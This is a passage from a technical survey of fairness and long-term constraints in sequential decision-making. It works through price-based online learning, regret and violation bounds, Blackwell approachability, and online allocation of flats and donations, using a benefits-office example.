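where *u*(*t*) is what a person receives at step *t* and γ is slightly below 1. If *u* is never more than 1, *Z* can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100, and an event loses half its weight after 69 steps. An ordinary total has no such ceiling.

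They tested this with ten people, two of whom always have high needs, competing for two items at each step. A learning program with full totals shared the items fairly over runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than a program with no memory. Programs with discounted totals kept inequality low, and γ = 0.99 worked well for both fairness measures they tried.

This failure comes from how the programs learn, not from the count itself. Every program trained for a million steps, which is only 100 complete runs at the longest length. A fixed formula such as Efron's works equally well however many patients have joined, because it uses only the difference between two totals. Discounting also changes the goal. If the office discounts old decisions, an imbalance from January may fade from the count before anyone corrects it, and the rates for the year can still be too far apart.

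Kumar and Yeoh consider some forgetting desirable. In one of their examples, Alice is alone for ten steps and receives everything, and then Bob arrives. A program that equalises full totals gives everything to Bob until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. Counting approvals as a share of applications avoids this problem, since nobody refused Bob anything before he came. But one person's result still depends on what happened to other people.

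### Like cases on different days

Suppose two people in group A send the office identical borderline files a month apart. The office approves the first but refuses the second because group A's approval rate has risen since then. The second person didn't cause the rise and doesn't benefit from the approvals behind it. Individual fairness, a widely held principle, requires that similar people get similar treatment.

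Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, turn this into a condition on decisions over time. If persons *i* and *j* arrive within *K* steps of each other, their outcomes *y* must satisfy

| *y*(*i*) − *y*(*j*) | ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*) + γ,

where *d* measures how different their files are and γ, here, is a small tolerance. Identical files must get almost the same outcome. For yes-or-no decisions, that means the same answer, so a shield that approves one and refuses the other within *K* steps breaks the rule.

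Making overrides random instead of certain doesn't fully answer the complaint. Heidari and Krause argue that people care mainly about the outcome they get, not the probabilities behind it. But they find that requiring equal outcomes can make learning impossible for yes-or-no decisions, so they require similar probabilities for those instead.

The algorithm moves each new prediction to the nearest value consistent with the last *K* decisions. The condition does not cover all past decisions, because a first mistake would then bind every later one. This adjustment delays the switch to a better rule by at most *K*/γ cases, which is 500 cases when *K* = 50 and γ = 0.1.

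Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, also reject strict equality over time, but they allow change in one direction only. Their condition, fairness in hindsight, requires that each person do at least about as well as similar people did before. They compare it to legal precedent. In their example, a bank enters a new market without knowing whether young borrowers are more or less likely to default. If it must treat everyone of the same age alike forever, its first loan may commit it to a bad policy, and its losses relative to the best fair rule grow in proportion to the number of applicants. If it may treat later applicants better, it can start with small loans for everyone and raise them once it has learned who repays, and its losses grow more slowly than the number of applicants. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) extends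 the condition beyond individual fairness, including to cases where different groups may have different allowances.

This one-way condition would protect the second applicant, but it works badly with a running count. Once the office had approved one kind of file, it could never refuse that kind again, so it could close a gap only by permanently relaxing the standard for the group that was behind. When chance later put that group ahead, the office would have to relax the other group's standard too. It couldn't keep relaxing standards for long on a limited budget.

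A better reply draws on a suggestion by Cano and colleagues to penalize overrides more heavily when the model is confident, so that the shield mostly changes files where the arguments for approval and refusal are nearly equal. A person who loses out from such a change had only a weak claim to a different answer. Cano and colleagues used the same penalty for every override in their experiments, so the results don't show how well this works. The two-applicant example also shows that a strict limit can still force the shield to override a clear case at the end of a window.

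The office could also penalize the shield very heavily for turning approvals into refusals. A shield can always meet a parity limit by approving everyone, so it can always avoid such changes if it accounts for this from the start. Nobody would then do worse than under the model alone. A refused applicant could still point to someone with the same file who was approved, but the shield would not have caused the refusal. However, the office would make more payments to people who don't qualify.

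A fixed rule that decides at random can also give identical applicants different answers, but it gives them the same chance, whereas under a running count their chances depend on when they apply. If applicants can neither see the count nor choose when to apply, nobody can know in advance whom this will favour, which is a reason to keep the current count private until the window closes.

The office can also limit how often the chance changes. If it updates the treatment of borderline files only once a week, applicants in the same week face the same rule, but the office corrects errors later. With 25 applicants from a group each week and an approval rate of 60 per cent, the count typically drifts by about 2.4 approvals before the next update.

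## When the population is unknown or changing

Suppose the benefits office can afford to approve 40 per cent of its applicants, and all applicants' scores, whatever their group, follow group B's distribution in the earlier table. With a threshold of 0.5, the office approves exactly 40 per cent. If a large local employer closes and the scores shift to group A's distribution, the office approves 70 per cent at the same threshold.

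A stateless model can't detect this, so it makes the same decision on a file with a score of 0.7 before and after the closure. Some files may mention the closure, but none of them shows how many other strong files are arriving. The only fixed rule with an expected rate of 40 per cent for every possible mix of applicants is to give each file a 40 per cent chance regardless of its contents. Any other rule misses the target if all the applicants have the kind of file it treats differently. On the original applicants, giving every file the same chance produces 48 mistakes per 100 people, compared with 24 for the threshold.

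A program that counts decisions could keep the rate down, but it also has to choose which files to refuse. Efron's coin doesn't use the contents of the files, and a fairness shield needs the probabilities of the next cases to plan its overrides efficiently. The office needs a method that finds the right threshold as files arrive.

### Rounds, rewards and constraint values

Researchers study this problem as online learning with long-term constraints. In each round *t*, from 1 to *T*, a decider chooses *x*(*t*), which earns a reward f_t(*x*(*t*)) and has a constraint value g_t(*x*(*t*)). A positive constraint value means that the decision uses more than its share of the limit. Single rounds may do this as long as the total stays small. Two quantities measure success:

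- total violation = Σ g_t(*x*(*t*));
- regret = Σ f_t(*x*\*) − Σ f_t(*x*(*t*)),

where *x*\* is a benchmark, such as the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. If both grow more slowly than *T*, the average violation and the average regret per case shrink to zero or below.

For the 40 per cent cap, an approval has a constraint value of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a refusal has a value of −0.4. After *T* cases, the total violation is the number of approvals minus 0.4*T*. Let the reward for approving someone with score *s* be *s* − 0.5, and the reward for a refusal be zero. With no cap, the office would approve anyone who is more likely than not to be eligible. One unit of lost reward corresponds to two extra expected mistakes.

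### The constraint-price algorithm

The method puts a price, λ, on using up the limit. Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints*, give a version for deciders who see each case before deciding, as the office does. The price starts at zero. For each case, the program

1. works out the reward and constraint value of every possible decision;
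2. chooses the decision *x* with the highest f_t(*x*) − λ(*t*) × g_t(*x*);
3. sets λ(*t* + 1) = max{ 0, λ(*t*) + η × g_t(*x*(*t*)) }.

The step size η determines how fast the price reacts. If there are several constraints, each has its own price, and step 2 subtracts all the charges.

In the office, approving is worth *s* − 0.5 − 0.6λ and refusing is worth 0.4λ, so the program approves a file if *s* ≥ 0.5 + λ. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.06 after an approval and drops by 0.04 after a refusal, but never falls below zero. Five cases might go as follows.

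| Case | Score | Price before | Worth of approving | Worth of refusing | Decision | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | Approve | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.364 | 0.024 | Approve | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.028 | 0.048 | Refuse | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.052 | 0.032 | Approve | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.14 | −0.284 | 0.056 | Refuse | 0.10 |

Cases 3 and 4 have the same score but get different answers, so the complaint about like cases on different days applies here too.

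The office has approved three people when its cap allowed two, so the total violation is 1. The final price divided by the step size is 0.10/0.1, which is also 1. In general, the final price limits the violation, and the proof takes two lines:

λ(*t* + 1) ≥ λ(*t*) + η × g_t(*x*(*t*)) for every *t*, because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as either.

Adding these up from λ(1) = 0 gives λ(*T* + 1) ≥ η × Σ g_t(*x*(*t*)), so total violation ≤ λ(*T* + 1)/η.

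The proof makes no assumption about who applies, but it is useful only if the price stays low. In this example, it must. No score exceeds 1, so the program never approves anyone while the price is above 0.5. An approval can therefore raise the price to at most 0.56, so the office can exceed its cap by at most 5.6 approvals. The sum in the proof can start at any case, so the same limit applies to every run of consecutive cases. Out of 1,000 applicants, the program approves at most 405, whatever their scores. The old threshold of 0.5 would approve about 700 after the employer closes.

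The price also reaches the new threshold quickly. If it is zero when the employer closes, the program at first approves the 60 per cent of applicants who score 0.7 or 0.9, and the price rises by an average of 0.02 per case. It reaches 0.2 after about ten cases and two excess approvals. Above that level, the program refuses files scoring 0.7 and the price tends to fall, so it hovers around 0.2. The program then approves most files scoring 0.9 and enough of those scoring 0.7 to reach 40 per cent on average.

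Because the price can't fall below zero, an office that receives few strong files in spring can't carry all its spare approvals over to autumn, though one with a yearly budget might want to. Chiefari and colleagues add a stopping rule for budgets that must not be exceeded. Once less than one unit of the budget is left, the program takes an action that uses no resources. At the benefits office, this would mean refusing everyone who applies after the money runs out, however strong their files.

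### One number as memory

The program needs to store only one number per constraint. It doesn't need the earlier files or even the count of approvals, since two offices with different histories but the same stored numbers treat the next file identically. The language model can stay stateless. It can score each file in a separate call while the program compares the score with the threshold, or the program can supply the current numbers with each file.

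Prices can also handle the office's goal for groups A and B. The five-point limit becomes two constraints, one for each direction of the gap. If the groups are equal in size, the price would settle at a level that lowers every score in group A, and raises every score in group B, by about 0.2. The office calculated the same adjustment earlier, but it needed both groups' score distributions to do so. Similar prices can ration scarce goods, such as empty flats, as claims arrive.

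To see how much accuracy the office loses while the price is still adjusting, square the update in step 3:

λ(*t* + 1)² ≤ λ(*t*)² + 2η × λ(*t*) × g_t(*x*(*t*)) + η² × g_t(*x*(*t*))².

Adding this up over all rounds puts a limit on −Σ λ(*t*) × g_t(*x*(*t*)). Step 2 guarantees that the chosen decision is worth at least as much as the benchmark's at the current price. Together these give

regret ≤ Σ λ(*t*) × g_t(*x*\*) + (η/2) × Σ g_t(*x*(*t*))².

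The last term is at most 0.18η*T* in the office, since no constraint value exceeds 0.6 in absolute value. The other term depends on the population. If applicants come independently from a stable population, today's price depends only on past cases, so it is independent of the next one. A benchmark rule that respects the cap on average has an expected constraint value of zero or less, so this term is at most zero on average. The expected regret is then at most 0.18η*T*, even though the program never learns what the population looks like.

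A small step size therefore reduces regret but allows more violation. A step size of 1/√*T* makes both grow with √*T*. For 10,000 applicants, η is 0.01, the expected regret is at most 18 (36 extra mistakes), and the office exceeds its cap by at most about 51 approvals, or half a percentage point. At this step size, the price takes about 100 cases to adjust after the closure instead of ten.

### How the guarantees improved

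Much of the literature studies a harder version, in which the decider must choose before seeing the reward and the constraint value. An office would face this if it had to publish each day's threshold before opening the files. These methods usually combine gradient descent with a penalty weight on constraint violations. After each round, they move the decision a small step in the direction that would have increased the reward minus the penalty weight times the violation.

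Mahdavi and colleagues began this line of work with *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011), which considers limits on the long-run total. They show that a simple fixed penalty can't keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than *T*, and they offer three algorithms with adjustable trade-offs. The first has regret of order *T*^(1/2) and violation of order *T*^(3/4), the second has regret of order *T*^(3/4) and no violation, and the third has *T*^(2/3) for both. The exponents matter a lot in practice, as the table shows by giving each quantity as a share of all cases, ignoring constants.

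| Order of growth | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| *T*^(1/2) | 1% | 0.1% |
| *T*^(2/3) | 4.6% | 1% |
| *T*^(3/4) | 10% | 3.2% |

Later work reduced the violation to order √*T* or less, often by assuming Slater's condition, which requires some option to satisfy every constraint with room to spare. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* that a 2020 algorithm for fixed constraints achieved √*T* regret under this condition and kept total violation below a constant. When the constraints vary at random, a 2017 algorithm achieved √*T* regret and √*T* violation.

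The cap easily meets Slater's condition, because refusing everyone leaves room of 0.4 per case. If the office must also approve at least 35 per cent of applicants, refusals lower one price and raise the other, and no rule leaves more than 2.5 percentage points of room on both sides. Chiefari and colleagues show that even when constraints conflict, the prices very probably stay below a level inversely proportional to the room available. Their algorithm doesn't require the amount of room as an input. If the office must approve exactly 40 per cent, there is no room, and guarantees of this kind become useless.

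*Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) handles random constraints without assuming that some option satisfies them with room to spare. Its algorithm keeps a running total of violation, and the weight it gives the constraints grows exponentially with that total. Before each update, it subtracts a correction from the total to keep the weight from growing out of control. Expected regret is of order √*T* and expected violation is of order √*T* log *T*. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) obtains similar bounds for problems in which each decision affects the next situation.

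Many guarantees also require the decider to know *T* in advance, and they may do little to limit violations in earlier rounds. If *T* is a million, a violation bound of order √*T* allows about 1,000 excess approvals at any point, so it places no restriction on the first 100 cases. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) achieves regret and violation of order √*t*, up to logarithms, after every round *t*, without knowing when the process will end. This is closer to what an office needs if someone might check its running rate on any day. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (2026) reduces violation below order √*T* while keeping regret at that order.

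These results differ in how they measure violation. Sarkar and Sinha add up only the positive constraint values, so a later round can't compensate for an earlier excess. This suits limits such as a maximum safe dose, where a low dose tomorrow doesn't undo an overdose today. It doesn't suit an approval rate, because each approval would count as a violation of 0.6 that no number of refusals could offset. The right measure for the office is the net total, which Yu and colleagues use for random constraints.

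A different difficulty arises when the decider has to learn a rule that every decision must satisfy. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, note that the learner must start with some actions known to be safe, since it can't make up for a mistake later. They also show that much of the difficulty disappears if the constraint only has to hold on average. In this respect, a population-level specification is easier to learn than a rule about single cases.

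### When no method can match hindsight

The regret bound for the price algorithm relied on a stable population. Without one, the benchmark may violate the limit mostly when the price is high and comply mostly when it is low, so the term Σ λ(*t*) × g_t(*x*\*) can grow in proportion to *T*. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that in general no method can both respect a long-run limit and earn as much as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

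Their counterexample is a game against an opponent called Nature. In each round, the decider spends or holds back and Nature makes the round mild or harsh, with neither seeing the other's choice beforehand. These option names are illustrative. The decider must keep its long-run average penalty at or below zero.

| | Mild round | Harsh round |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
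| Hold back | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

Let *q* be the share of harsh rounds. Always spending gives an average penalty of 2*q* − 1, so it is allowed if at most half the rounds are harsh, and it then earns 1 per round. If *q* is above one half, the best fixed plan spends with probability 1/(2*q*) and earns ½ + 1/(2*q*) − *q* per round. These earnings fall to zero when every round is harsh.

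Nature can exploit this by watching how often the decider spends. It chooses harsh rounds until the decider has spent in no more than three-quarters of all rounds so far, then chooses the same number of mild rounds and starts again. A decider that never cuts back faces harsh rounds forever and has an average penalty above one half, while one that does cut back gives up reward that, in hindsight, it could have kept.

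Suppose the first 100 rounds are harsh and the next 100 are mild, and the decider spends in 75 of the harsh rounds and all of the mild ones. The total reward is 75 − 25 + 100 = 150, or 0.75 per round. But only half of the 200 rounds were harsh, so always spending would have satisfied the limit and earned 1 per round. Mannor and colleagues show that the decider's average reward is at most 7/8 at the end of every such cycle, so the shortfall persists however long the game lasts.

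The office has a similar problem even though it sees each file before deciding. Suppose 200 people apply and the cap allows 80 approvals. The first 100 applicants all score 0.7, and the next 100 will either all score 0.9 or all score 0.1. If the office approves *a* of the first 100, it can approve 80 − *a* later. Compared with the best rule in hindsight, it loses 0.2*a* if the later applicants are strong and 0.2 × (80 − *a*) if they are weak. The worst-case loss is smallest at *a* = 40, where it is 8 in either case. With ten times as many applicants, the loss is ten times as large.

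Remembering every earlier file wouldn't help, because the office lacks information about the future. It can still respect the cap, since the bound of 5.6 excess approvals holds for any sequence of applicants. An unpredictable population makes it harder to approve the right people within the cap.

### Weaker benchmarks

When no decider can match the best rule in hindsight, we need a weaker target. Mannor and colleagues get one by replacing the reward in hindsight with its convex hull, the highest convex function that lies nowhere above it. In effect, the benchmark must respect the limit separately in each stretch of time. In the game, the best plan for 100 harsh rounds earns 0 per round and the best plan for 100 mild rounds earns 1, so the target for the two stretches together is ½ per round instead of 1.

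A decider can reach this target by forecasting Nature's next move and choosing the best plan for the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that events forecast at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. For a single constraint, Mannor and colleagues prove that no continuous benchmark above the hull is attainable. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to discontinuous benchmarks. It also gives an algorithm for choosing which of an AI system's decisions an expert should check. The algorithm reaches the hull on any sequence of cases, and it reaches the original, higher benchmark when the cases come independently from one population.

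In Mannor and colleagues' game, the decider can attain the full benchmark if the penalty depends only on what the decider does. This exception does not cover the office. Every approval there uses the same amount of the cap, but the benchmark is a rule applied to the files, so the number of approvals it produces depends on who applies. The exception covers only benchmarks that don't depend on the files, such as approving a fixed share of applicants at random.

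Sarkar and Sinha compare the decider only with rules that satisfy the constraint in every round. This is a very weak standard for an approval rate. Even if rules may randomise, one qualifies only if it never gives any file more than a 40 per cent chance of approval, so it can't favour strong files by much. Castiglioni and colleagues object that such a benchmark goes against the basic idea of a long-term constraint.

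*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise, the *K*-benchmark, which must respect the limit over every window of *K* rounds. With *K* = 1, it must comply in every round, and as *K* grows it approaches the benchmark that Mannor and colleagues proved unattainable. An office that already reports its rates every month could naturally use a month as the window.

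Castiglioni and colleagues keep the original benchmark but aim for only a fraction of its reward. If some option satisfies every constraint with room ρ to spare, their algorithm guarantees a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of that reward, minus a term of order √*T*, and keeps violation to order √*T*. Chiefari and colleagues prove the same share for deciders who see each case before choosing. With ρ = 0.4, the office can be sure of about 29 per cent of the best possible reward, however the applicants change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes this fraction as the state of the art when an opponent chooses both rewards and constraints. The guarantee is low because it covers the worst possible sequence. When the population is stable, the same algorithms have regret of order √*T* against the full benchmark, and the office doesn't have to know in advance whether it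 will be stable.

Most of these methods need the constraint value after each decision. The algorithm from Gibbs and colleagues is an exception, because it gets feedback on errors only for the decisions an expert checks. The office always knows whether it has approved someone, but if the goal concerns error rates, the constraint values may be late, missing or noisy, as in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026).

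### Steering an average into a target set

Prices work well for a few separate limits. A more general theory, introduced by David Blackwell in the 1950s, covers any goal that requires a list of averages to end up inside a convex set. *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* (Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz, 2021) applies this theory to fairness between groups.

In each round, the decision and the outcome produce a list of numbers, such as one entry for approvals in group A and another for approvals in group B. The decider wants the average of these lists to approach a target set, such as all pairs of rates within five points of each other. After each round, the decider

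1. finds the point in the target set that is closest to the current average;
2. subtracts that point from the average, which shows how far off each entry is and in which direction;
3. uses these differences as weights and picks the decision rule with the lowest expected weighted total against the worst possible outcomes.

The differences act as penalty weights. With a single cap, there is only one difference, which is the amount by which the office's current average exceeds the cap, or zero if the office is below it.

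Chzhen and colleagues prove that the decider can reach a closed convex target set if and only if, for every way that outcomes might depend on the files and groups, some fixed rule would put the expected list inside the set. A stateless model could use the right fixed rule if someone knew in advance how outcomes would depend on the files and groups. The decider with memory doesn't need to know this, because it can respond to the running average instead.

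In their setting, the decider doesn't see the applicant's group until after the decision. The benefits office would be in this position if its files left out the group and applicants reported it on a separate form after the decision. Files and groups come from a fixed but unknown distribution, while an opponent chooses the outcomes. The decider makes forecasts, such as a 70 per cent chance of eligibility. Demographic parity here means the two groups receive the same average forecast.

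Parity is compatible with forecasts that are calibrated over all applicants together, but such forecasts may be of little use. In the proof, the decider gives everyone the same forecast, equal to the overall share of positive outcomes. If groups A and B are the same size, and 60 and 40 per cent of them are eligible, a forecast of 50 per cent for everyone satisfies both conditions. It doesn't help the office decide whom to approve, and it is ten points too low for group A and ten too high for group B.

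If the forecasts must be calibrated within each group, the decider faces a trade-off. It depends on the total variation distance between the groups' files, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of each kind of file. It is 0 if the groups' files have the same distribution and 1 if every file reveals the group. For the scores in the earlier table, it is

½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3.

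Suppose outcomes depend on the file but not directly on the group. Chzhen and colleagues show that in the worst case, apart from a small rounding error, the best achievable combinations satisfy

calibration error + parity gap = total variation distance,

where the calibration error is the sum of both groups' errors. With a distance of 0.3, the office can have perfect calibration and a gap of 30 points, or a gap of five points and a calibration error of 0.25.

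In the worst case, everyone who scores 0.7 or 0.9 is eligible and nobody else is. These scores belong to 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, so for forecasts to be right for both groups, their average must be 30 points higher for group A. Each point by which the office narrows that gap adds a point to the calibration error.

The result is worse if outcomes can depend directly on the group. In the extreme case, everyone in group A is eligible and nobody in group B is, whatever their files contain. The correct forecasts for the two groups then differ by 100 points, but a decider who sees only the files can't separate the groups' average forecasts by more than 30. This leaves a calibration error of at least 0.7 even if the office gives up on parity, and limiting the gap to five points raises that minimum to 0.95. A decider who learns the groups afterwards can measure these errors,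 but still can't tell identical files from different groups apart when making the forecasts.

A decider that aims for low regret within each group faces a similar obstacle. Chzhen and colleagues show that this is possible if the group has no bearing on rewards or outcomes, or if the files fully reveal it. It may be impossible if the group does have a bearing and the files don't fully reveal it. A decider that sees the group before deciding can run a separate learning algorithm for each group.

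The decider may also not know the groups' sizes or the distance between their files at the start, so it may not know the exact target set. Chzhen and colleagues re-estimate the set after rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and steer towards the latest estimate. This reaches the same goals if the estimates improve fast enough, but it requires more memory than a price does, because the program has to estimate how often each kind of file occurs in each group. Counting works if there are only five possible scores, but not if the program treats every applicant's full text as a separate kind of file.

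## Sharing out limited goods as claims arrive

An office that goes slightly over a cap on its approval rate can make up for it later, but an office with 50 empty flats can't house a 51st family. Researchers call this an online allocation problem. Claims arrive one at a time, and the decider must settle each one for good before seeing the next. As before, decision *x*(*t*) earns a reward f_t(*x*(*t*)), but it now also uses b_t(*x*(*t*)) of a fixed stock, the budget *B*, and the total must satisfy

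Σ b_t(*x*(*t*)) ≤ *B*.

In a related version, the recipients stay the same and the goods arrive one at a time, as when a food bank divides donations among charities. Let v_i be the value that recipient *i* puts on a set of goods. Two common measures of fairness among *n* recipients are

- envy of *i* towards *j* = max{ 0, v_i(*j*'s goods) − v_i(*i*'s goods) };
- proportional share of *i* = v_i(all the goods) / *n*.

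Suppose a shelter and a soup kitchen divide some donations. If the shelter values its own goods at 30 and the kitchen's at 50, its envy is 20. Its proportional share is half of 80, or 40, so it is also 10 short of its share.

### Fifty flats for a hundred families

*Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) studies a decider who must choose *k* of *n* candidates as they appear. The decider knows *n* and the distribution of candidates' values, and there are only finitely many possible values. The benchmark is the total value of the *k* best candidates, chosen after all *n* have appeared.

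Suppose 100 families apply for the office's 50 flats, and each family is equally likely to have a need score of 1, 2 or 3. On average, the office can house every family with a score of 3 and half of those with a score of 2. Until the flats run out, a fixed rule can match these proportions by approving every family with a 3, tossing a coin for each family with a 2 and refusing every family with a 1.

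This rule selects 50 families on average, with a standard deviation of five. In some years the flats run out early and the last families with a score of 3 get nothing, while in other years some flats stay empty. The total score of the housed families falls short of the benchmark by about 5.3 points on average. With 10,000 families and 5,000 flats, the shortfall is about 53 points.

Changing the rule on a fixed schedule doesn't solve the problem. Arlotto and Gurvich call a policy non-adaptive if, while stock remains, the chance of approval depends only on the candidate's value and place in the queue. They prove that every such policy loses at least an amount proportional to √*n*, where *n* is the number of candidates, unless the stock is very small or very large compared with *n*.

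Their alternative, the budget-ratio rule, calculates one number before each decision:

ratio = flats left / families left, including the current one.

The rule accepts a score *s* if the ratio is at least

½ × [ P(score above *s*) + P(score of *s* or more) ].

The highest score is an exception, since the rule always accepts it while stock remains. In the example, the threshold for a score of 2 is halfway between 1/3 and 2/3, or 0.5. For a score of 1 it is halfway between 2/3 and 1, or about 0.83. With five flats and ten families, the decisions might go as follows.

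| Family | Score | Flats left | Families left | Ratio | Lowest score accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 2 | Approve |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 3 | Refuse |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 | Approve |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | 3 | Refuse |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 2 | Approve |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 3 | Refuse |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | Approve |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 | Refuse |
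| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | Refuse |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | Approve |

The housed families' scores add up to 13, the highest total possible with this queue. An office that approved every family scoring 2 or 3 until the flats ran out would have reached only 11, with no flat left for the seventh or tenth family.

When the ratio is at or just above 0.5, the rule approves two-thirds of families on average, which pushes the ratio down. Just below 0.5, it approves one-third, which pushes the ratio up. The ratio therefore stays near 0.5 until almost the end of the queue, so the rule mistakenly refuses a 3 or approves a 1 only among the last few families. In this example, the average loss is less than one point however many families apply. Arlotto and Gurvich prove that, for any given distribution of values, the loss never exceeds a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *k*.

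That constant can be large if some values are rare. In an example that Arlotto and Gurvich credit to Robert Kleinberg, the middle of three values has probability 2ε and there are about 1/ε² candidates. Even the best possible policy then loses an amount proportional to 1/ε, and so again to √*n*. The bounded loss is therefore most useful to an office with a few broad categories of need and many applicants in each.

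A rule can also use up the stock at the right speed but give some flats to the wrong families. Arlotto and Gurvich examine an earlier method, from Wu and colleagues, that recalculates each family's chance of approval so that the expected use of flats always matches the ratio. Suppose there are flats for exactly a third of the families. When the ratio happens to rise above one-third, this method approves some 2s, and when it falls below one-third, the method refuses some 3s. The flats last until nearly the end, but the loss from these mistakes grows with *n*. The budget-ratio rule wouldn't approve any 2s until the ratio reached 0.5.

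If flats are very scarce, a fixed rule does almost as well. When there are flats for at most a sixth of the families, the office can approve only 3s until the flats are gone, because there will almost certainly be enough 3s to fill them. Arlotto and Gurvich's bound for this case limits the expected loss to three points, however many families there are.

### Prices below zero

The budget-ratio rule requires the office to know how scores are distributed. Constraint prices can manage a stock without that knowledge, as in *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems* (2020). Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *Regularized Online Allocation Problems*, add a term for fairness, so that the decider maximises

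Σ f_t(*x*(*t*)) + *T* × *r*(average use of each resource).

The second term depends on the totals and can't be split into a separate reward for each decision. One version is max-min fairness,

*r* = λ × min over *j* of ( a_j / ρ_j ),

where a_j is the average use of resource *j* per round, ρ_j is its budget per round, and λ here is the weight that the decider gives to fairness. In their main application, a website chooses which advertisement to show each visitor, and each advertiser's contract sets the budget for one resource.

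Without the fairness term, the price of a resource falls when the website uses less of it than planned, but never below zero. An advertisement that few people click on may never appear, even at a price of zero. The fairness term lets the price become negative, so the website effectively subsidises advertisers whose advertisements have appeared too few times. Under max-min fairness, the subsidies, each multiplied by its ρ_j, can't add up to more than λ.

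Suppose two advertisers may each have up to half of the displays, and λ is 0.1. The subsidies can total at most 0.2 per display. If a visitor has a 30 per cent chance of clicking on the first advertisement and 15 per cent on the second, the website shows the first when both prices are zero. A full subsidy of 0.2 raises the second advertisement's score from 0.15 to 0.35, so the website shows it instead. The office could similarly treat grants to each group as a resource and subsidise the group that is furthest behind.

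The guarantees are of the same kind as for prices without a fairness term. Regret is of order √*T* in a stable population, but against an opponent the method is guaranteed only a fixed fraction of the best result in hindsight. In tests on an advertising problem, Balseiro and colleagues could make the displays much fairer while losing only a few clicks. But the fairness term is part of the objective, so a large enough reward can outweigh it, and an office with a strict five-point limit would still need a constraint.

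### Giving each item to a random recipient

When goods arrive over time and the recipients stay the same, the simplest rule without memory gives each item to a random recipient. Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time*, compare this rule with one that uses the full history. Each recipient values each item between 0 and 1, and an opponent chooses the values of the next item after seeing who received the earlier ones. The aim is to make the largest envy between any two recipients, divided by the number of items *T*, shrink to zero as *T* grows.

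The opponent can do no better against the random rule than to make every item worth 1 to everyone. Each item then raises or lowers the difference between two recipients' totals by 1, each with probability 1/*n*. After *T* items, this difference has a standard deviation of √(2*T*/*n*). For two charities and 10,000 items, the larger of the two envies averages about 80, or 0.8 per cent of the number of items. For *n* recipients, the expected largest envy is at most of order √(*T* log *T* / *n*).

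Giving each item to the most envious charity, an obvious way to use the history, can be far worse than choosing at random. With two charities, the opponent can keep offering an item that is nearly worthless to the more envious one and worth 1 to the other. The more envious charity gains almost nothing, while the other's envy rises by 1. The largest envy therefore grows by about 1 for every two items, reaching about 5,000 after 10,000 items.

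Benade and colleagues' algorithm instead gives each pair of recipients a penalty that grows exponentially with the envy between them. At every step, the sum of these penalties is at least as large as the probability that some envy would end above a target if all the remaining items went to random recipients. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, the sum is below 1.
2. A random choice of recipient would not increase the sum on average, so at least one choice doesn't increase it. The algorithm picks the recipient that makes the sum smallest.
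3. At the end, any envy above the target would by itself contribute more than 1 to the sum. The sum is still below 1, so no envy exceeds the target.

The target is 10√(*T* log *n* / *n*). The algorithm replaces log *T* with log *n* in the bound and guarantees the bound every time, not just on average. Benade and colleagues also prove that an opponent can force envy of order (*T*/*n*)^(*r*/2) on any algorithm, for every *r* below 1. Against such an opponent, even a perfect memory improves the guarantee by little more than a logarithmic factor.

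To see how the opponent can create envy despite the algorithm's memory, suppose the first item is worth 1 to both charities and the shelter gets it. The next item is worth 1 to the shelter but only 0.9 to the kitchen. If the kitchen gets this item, both charities have one item each, but the kitchen still envies the shelter by 0.1. The opponent can repeat this, adding 0.1 each time. The algorithm can make each repetition add less envy by letting the shelter get further ahead, but then the kitchen's envy starts out larger. The best compromise still leaves envy close to order √*T*.

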